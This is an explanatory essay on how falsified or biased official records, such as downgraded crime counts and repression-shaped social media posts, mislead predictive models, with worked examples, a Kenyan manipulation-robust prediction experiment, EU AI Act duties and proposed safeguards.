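Suppose two districts each have 200 assaults a year, but one reclassifies a quarter of its assaults as less serious offences and so records 150. If the police share out patrols in proportion to recorded assaults, that district gets 150/350, or 43%, and the other gets 57%, so about seven of every 100 patrols go to the wrong district.

Suppose the police replace this formula with a model that predicts next year's recorded assaults from this year's. It predicts 150 and 200, and a year later the districts report exactly those figures. The model passes its accuracy test because the people who supplied the false figure also supplied the one used to check the prediction. An anomaly detector, software that flags values far from the usual pattern, also finds nothing, because 150 is normal for that district.

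The detector would raise an alert if the district started recording assaults honestly, because the recorded number would jump by a third. Washington's 45% jump in recorded aggravated assaults may have come partly from more honest recording. A model trained on earlier years would have treated the whole increase as a rise in violence and advised the police accordingly.

Data with a steady bias can still show trends. If assaults rise by 10% in both districts, the recorded figures rise to 165 and 220, and the model gets the trend right in each. Its answer about whether violence is increasing in a district will be sound as long as the share of downgraded cases stays the same, but its comparison of the two districts will not be.

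A model that uses outside information can sometimes correct for manipulated figures. Suppose it predicts assaults from population and the number of bars, which are the same in both districts. It will predict the average, 175, for each, and the patrols will be split evenly. But the developers may notice that the prediction differs from the reported figure by 25 every year in each district, and add a separate adjustment for each one. The measured error then falls from 25 to zero, and the patrols go back to 43 and 57. More years of the same reports wouldn't help, because ten years of them total 1,500 and 2,000, the same ratio as in a single year.

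Patrols also affect what the police record. Suppose that 40 of each district's 200 assaults are normally discovered only because officers are nearby, and that this number rises and falls with the number of patrols. The dishonest district gets fewer patrols, finds fewer assaults and loses a few more patrols the next year. The last column of the table shows what happens if the same district leaves out a quarter of its cases of an offence that officers find only by patrolling, such as drug possession.

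| Year | Dishonest district's share of patrols, based on assaults | Share based on offences found only by patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 29.7% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 19.2% |

The loop adds less than two percentage points for assaults and then stops, because most victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. For drug offences, it continues until the district has almost no patrols.

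### Predictive policing and "dirty data"

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit it or be a victim of it. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) asked what such software might learn from data from police forces that had been breaking the law. They call data "dirty" if it was shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. This includes manipulated crime counts and records resulting from planted evidence or the arrest of innocent people.

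"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" (2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing systems during a period when official investigations or court-monitored settlements documented unlawful policing. In nine of them, data from that period were available to train or inform the software. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

The study therefore establishes an overlap in time but does not prove that the software used the data. Police forces and their suppliers rarely disclosed what data went into it. The evidence is strongest for Chicago. The study's abstract states that dirty data went directly into the city's predictive system, though the main text refers only to "strong evidence to suggest" this. Los Angeles police were already working with PredPol, a company whose software predicts where crimes will happen, when the city's 14,000 misrecorded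 assaults came to light in 2015. PredPol said it used only the type, place and time of each crime, so the misrecorded assaults would have corrupted one of its three inputs. But Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the software ever used those records, and they did not measure whether any system's predictions were wrong.

Richardson and colleagues are mostly concerned with too much policing, where arrests accumulate in neighbourhoods that officers already watch closely. They mention in a footnote that downgrading crimes has the opposite effect, because it draws officers away from people who need protection. A force can easily make both errors, and they would not cancel out, since the first adds minor offences to the records and the second removes serious ones.

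PredPol left out drug offences and traffic citations because the recorded numbers depend heavily on where officers choose to look. The last column of the table above shows why this is sensible. A rival product, HunchLab, used calls from the public to predict nuisance offences. Officers have less control over these calls, but people who distrust the police make fewer of them.

The main disagreement is over whether anyone can repair the rest of the data. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a founder of PredPol, argued that researchers should work hard to detect and correct biases instead of rejecting police data altogether. Richardson and colleagues think such correction may be impossible. Their view seems too pessimistic for misrecorded crimes, because English inspectors have estimated how many reported crimes each police force fails to record. It is more convincing for arrests that should never have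 happened, because there may be no original phone call to compare with the record.

They also point out that courts order police forces to change their practices but seldom do anything about the old data. Downgraded crimes present the same problem. A model trained on Washington's records for 2018 to 2025 will learn from the relabelled thefts even if every officer has been honest since.

### Models trained under repression

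Citizens can also distort the data a government relies on. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes the data authoritarian governments use to train AI less informative. People who fear punishment keep quiet, or use the puns, homophones and code words that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes. The censors' software then has few examples of what it is supposed to recognise.

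Yang tested this on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a real company's model for scoring political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). The more prior censorship and repression there had been, the less accurate the AI was. In an early abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang adds that accuracy fell more during crises and that more data did not easily fix this. Posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control, did improve accuracy.

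The comparison with official statistics is imperfect because the censors' software lacked examples, while a model trained on Washington's theft records would have plenty of examples with the wrong labels. But the Twitter result is useful evidence that a smaller amount of data that a reporter can't influence can be more useful than a larger amount that the reporter can.

### What changes for the people who supply the figures

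A trained model can use far more inputs than a formula on paper. Colombia's poverty score had about 24 questions, while a phone app in the Kenyan experiment described below recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use. Each input may matter less, but there are more of them to falsify and more for an inspector to check. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites work by Niehaus and colleagues, who found that extra indicators of poverty can make benefits reach the wrong people more often when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. It also cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to try to look poorer by under-reporting ownership of one by 16% in a later survey.

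The weights in a trained model are harder to see than a cutoff of 47 points. This makes manipulation harder to target but, as with any secret formula, also removes the bunching of scores near the cutoff that might expose it. People may still be able to infer hidden weights by testing the system. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to test a mobile lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rules, and taken $30,000 in a day. A police commander could run a slower version of the same test, without breaking any rule, by watching where the patrols go each week.

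AI that writes or codes records could make the figures better or worse, depending mostly on who controls it. In the Cambridgeshire pilot, a resident describes the crime before any officer has to choose an offence. If the police keep the original conversation where nobody can edit it, an inspector can compare it with the final record, as English inspectors already do with phone calls. Software that classifies every report the same way would also give a commander less opportunity to pressure a particular officer.

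Whoever sets up the software can reclassify thousands of cases at once. One Washington captain had to relabel 360 thefts, and another officer might have noticed any of those changes. Instructing the software to treat doubtful thefts as "taking property without right" would have the same effect across a whole city, and no officer would have to act against their conscience. This lowers *k*, the difficulty of manipulation in the earlier model.

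Generated text would also make invented records harder to spot. In the Colombian municipality with 45,000 identical interviews, the copying revealed the fabrication. A language model could invent 45,000 different families in much less time. A search for duplicates would then miss the fabrication, but visits to a few of the addresses would still reveal it.

### A Kenyan experiment with models that expect manipulation

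A rule-maker can also design the model to account for expected manipulation. Computer scientists had developed the theory, called strategic classification, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, knew of no earlier test on people with a real incentive to manipulate. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya and installed an app that recorded how each person used their phone. Kenyan lenders use similar apps to decide how much to lend.

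The experiment first measured how easily people could change each habit. Every week the app offered randomly chosen rewards, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. In the earlier model a reporter adds *b*/*k* units when each unit earns *b*, so *k* can be estimated from the size of people's responses. With rewards in US cents, *k* was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent per text would therefore lead to about 29 extra texts a week, while the same reward per call would lead to only about two extra calls. The person at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as the person at the 10th.

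Björkegren and colleagues then built two kinds of rule to guess things about each person, including income. The ordinary rule chose the weights that best fitted how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. The other, which they call strategy-robust, chose the weights that would fit best after people had responded. With a single input *x*, true value *y* and weight *b*, it minimises the average of

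[*y* − *a* − *b*(*x* + *b*/*k*)]²,

where *a* is a constant. The ordinary method leaves out the term *b*/*k*. The table shows how much each rule paid or deducted, in cents, when it rewarded people for using their phones like high earners.

| Behaviour | Difficulty of changing it (*k*) | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
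| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are hard to fake, and put much less on sent texts. The formula predicts that people trying to look richer would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule (0.395/0.035) and about three fewer under the strategy-robust rule, where they might also avoid some evening texts.

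In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, depending on what the rule predicted about them. Some saw only which characteristic the app predicted. Others also saw the weights and had a calculator that showed how much each action would earn. The next table gives the typical error, in dollars, across all the characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
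|---|---|---|
| On past data, with no reason to manipulate | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, weights secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, weights public | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the weights were published, the error was 23% higher under the ordinary rule and 9.3% higher under the strategy-robust rule than under the ordinary rule with secret weights. The ordinary rule looks slightly better on past data, so a government that chose a supplier by that test would choose the product that performs worse once the weights are published.

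Secrecy worked quite well in this experiment. When people couldn't see the weights, about 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that lost them money. But they had only a week for each challenge, much less time to learn than an agency that reports the same figure for ten years. The experimenters also never gave anyone a secret rule after showing them a public one for the same characteristic.

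The usual alternative is to retrain a model as people adapt. In Frankel and Kartik's example, ordinary recalibration achieved most of the possible improvement. Björkegren and colleagues simulate a case with three inputs in which retraining never produces a stable model. Each retrained model relies on whichever input people are not manipulating. People then switch to manipulating that input, and the next model goes back to relying on the first. The ordinary model's average squared error was 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. After retraining, the error in use fell to about 1,500, then returned to about 4,200. The strategy-robust rule had an error of about 7 both on training data and in use. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate a severe case, so the simulation shows only that retraining can fail.

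Governments can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even the better rule was a poor guide to who was rich. For income alone, the difference between the two public rules ($3.68 and $3.48) was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also mostly changed their real behavior, by sending fewer texts, whereas a crime record can be falsified without any change in policing.

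The method also needs an estimate of *k*, but no government could pay randomly chosen police districts to downgrade assaults to find out how easy it is. Asking people how hard manipulation is might be a substitute. An online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compares rules based on how hard behaviour was to fake in an experiment with rules based on answers to hypothetical questions. Their model predicts that the survey-based rule for income would achieve about four-fifths of the experiment-based rule's improvement, but the one for intelligence would achieve none of it. The survey answers implied that a call was about 1.4 times as hard to fake as a text, while in the experiment it was about 14 times as hard. Retired police commanders could probably say that thefts are easier to relabel than homicides, but not how much easier.

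### What European law and security guidance require

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties on the data behind such systems, but the duties relevant here do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses that Annex III lists as high-risk. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them for stand-alone systems in fields such as education, credit and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

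Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Developers must know where the data came from, state what the data are supposed to measure, and look for biases and gaps. The data must be as complete and free of errors as possible for their purpose. This could require a developer to ask why one district records so few assaults. But developers are only required to do their best, and one who has only the police's own records may not notice anything wrong with a count of 150 assaults.

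Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people. A system that keeps learning must also limit feedback loops like the one between patrols and records. The article requires protection against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data to change what a model does, but that protection is aimed at unauthorised outsiders, whereas the Washington captain worked for the department and had a valid password.

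Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. A lawyer could argue that false records are not representative, but the article does not explicitly require the data to be true. In policing, the organisation with this duty may also be the one that falsified the records.

None of these articles clearly covers an authorised reporter who lies, though Article 10 comes closest. Britain's crime map would be outside the Act unless somebody used it in the EU. Even then, the high-risk rules might not apply, because Annex III's entries on law enforcement concern people and evidence, not the ranking of streets.

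In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance that is voluntary and more technical. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, control who can use the data, encrypt it, and use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters a single character. A signature ties that code to a particular person, so others can check who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since.

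These measures would stop an intruder from editing crime records on their way to a model. But if an officer records a burglary as a theft and signs the entry, the signature will be valid and the hash will still match. The guidance warns about inaccurate information in training data, but its strongest tools protect data after someone has entered it.

### Safeguards against the cases already told

A provenance record shows where each entry came from. In all the cases in the next table, it would have identified the person responsible but would not have shown that any of the entries was false. It is still worth keeping, because investigators who find a false entry by other means need to know whom to question, and people may be more careful when their name is on an entry.

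| | Washington captain relabels thefts | Colombian officials copy interviews | German hospitals lower birth weights | American doctors use unnecessary heart pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change log | Shows edits after approval | Nothing, false from the start | Nothing, false from the start | Nothing, the record is true |
| Anomaly detection | Perhaps, if other districts use the charge less | Yes | Only in the totals | Only by comparing before and after a rule |
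| Second source | Emergency calls, in part | Household surveys, in the totals | None once the baby's weight has changed | Agrees with the report |
| Outside reviewer | Yes, by reading the narrative | Yes, by visiting the family | No | Only by judging the treatment |

Tighter access controls would have achieved little, because all these people were authorised. A change log is cheap and could help, but only if somebody reads it, and nobody in Washington did.

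A language model could take over the work of Washington's closed Staff Review Unit by comparing every crime report's narrative with its offence code and flagging mismatches, such as a "theft" whose narrative describes a forced door. This would be a better use of AI than looking for jumps in the totals, because it can expose a bias that has been steady for a decade. It would fail if the officer altered the narrative as well as the code, or if the same software wrote both.

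A model can also give an uncertainty range with its advice, but the usual calculation covers uncertainty about the next report, not about the real number of assaults. In the example of the two districts, the model predicted the reports perfectly, so its range around 43% would be too narrow. Suppose the police know from inspections elsewhere that districts record between 75% and 100% of assaults. Then 150 recorded assaults could mean 150 to 200 real ones, and 200 could mean 200 to 267. The first district's fair share of the patrols would be between 36% and 50%.

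Re-checking a few cases narrows that range far more than a better model could. Suppose inspectors listen to calls about 100 assaults in each district and find that the first district recorded 75 correctly and the second recorded all 100 correctly. Allowing for chance, the first district's true total is probably between 180 and 226. If the second district's recorded total is exact, the first should get between 47% and 53% of the patrols. An AI adviser would be more reliable with these 200 checked calls than with ten years of unchecked records.

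Human review of the advice adds little if the reviewer sees only the figures the system used. An official who receives a recommendation of 43 and 57 and looks up the recorded assaults will find that the recommendation matches them. The reviewer needs separate information, such as hospital admissions, or the power to send someone to check. The reviewer's own results should not depend on the answer, as the township official's did in Meritown.

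Governments can test an adviser for this weakness before they rely on it. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to see how many dishonest classes their method would catch, and a police force could do the same with crime reports. It could relabel a quarter of one district's assaults in a copy of the records, leave the narratives unchanged, and ask the system where to send patrols. A second version could add a hospital count that contradicts the police total, to see whether the system mentions the conflict or just uses the police total. The force would also need to test the system on the unaltered records, because a system that flags every district would otherwise pass.
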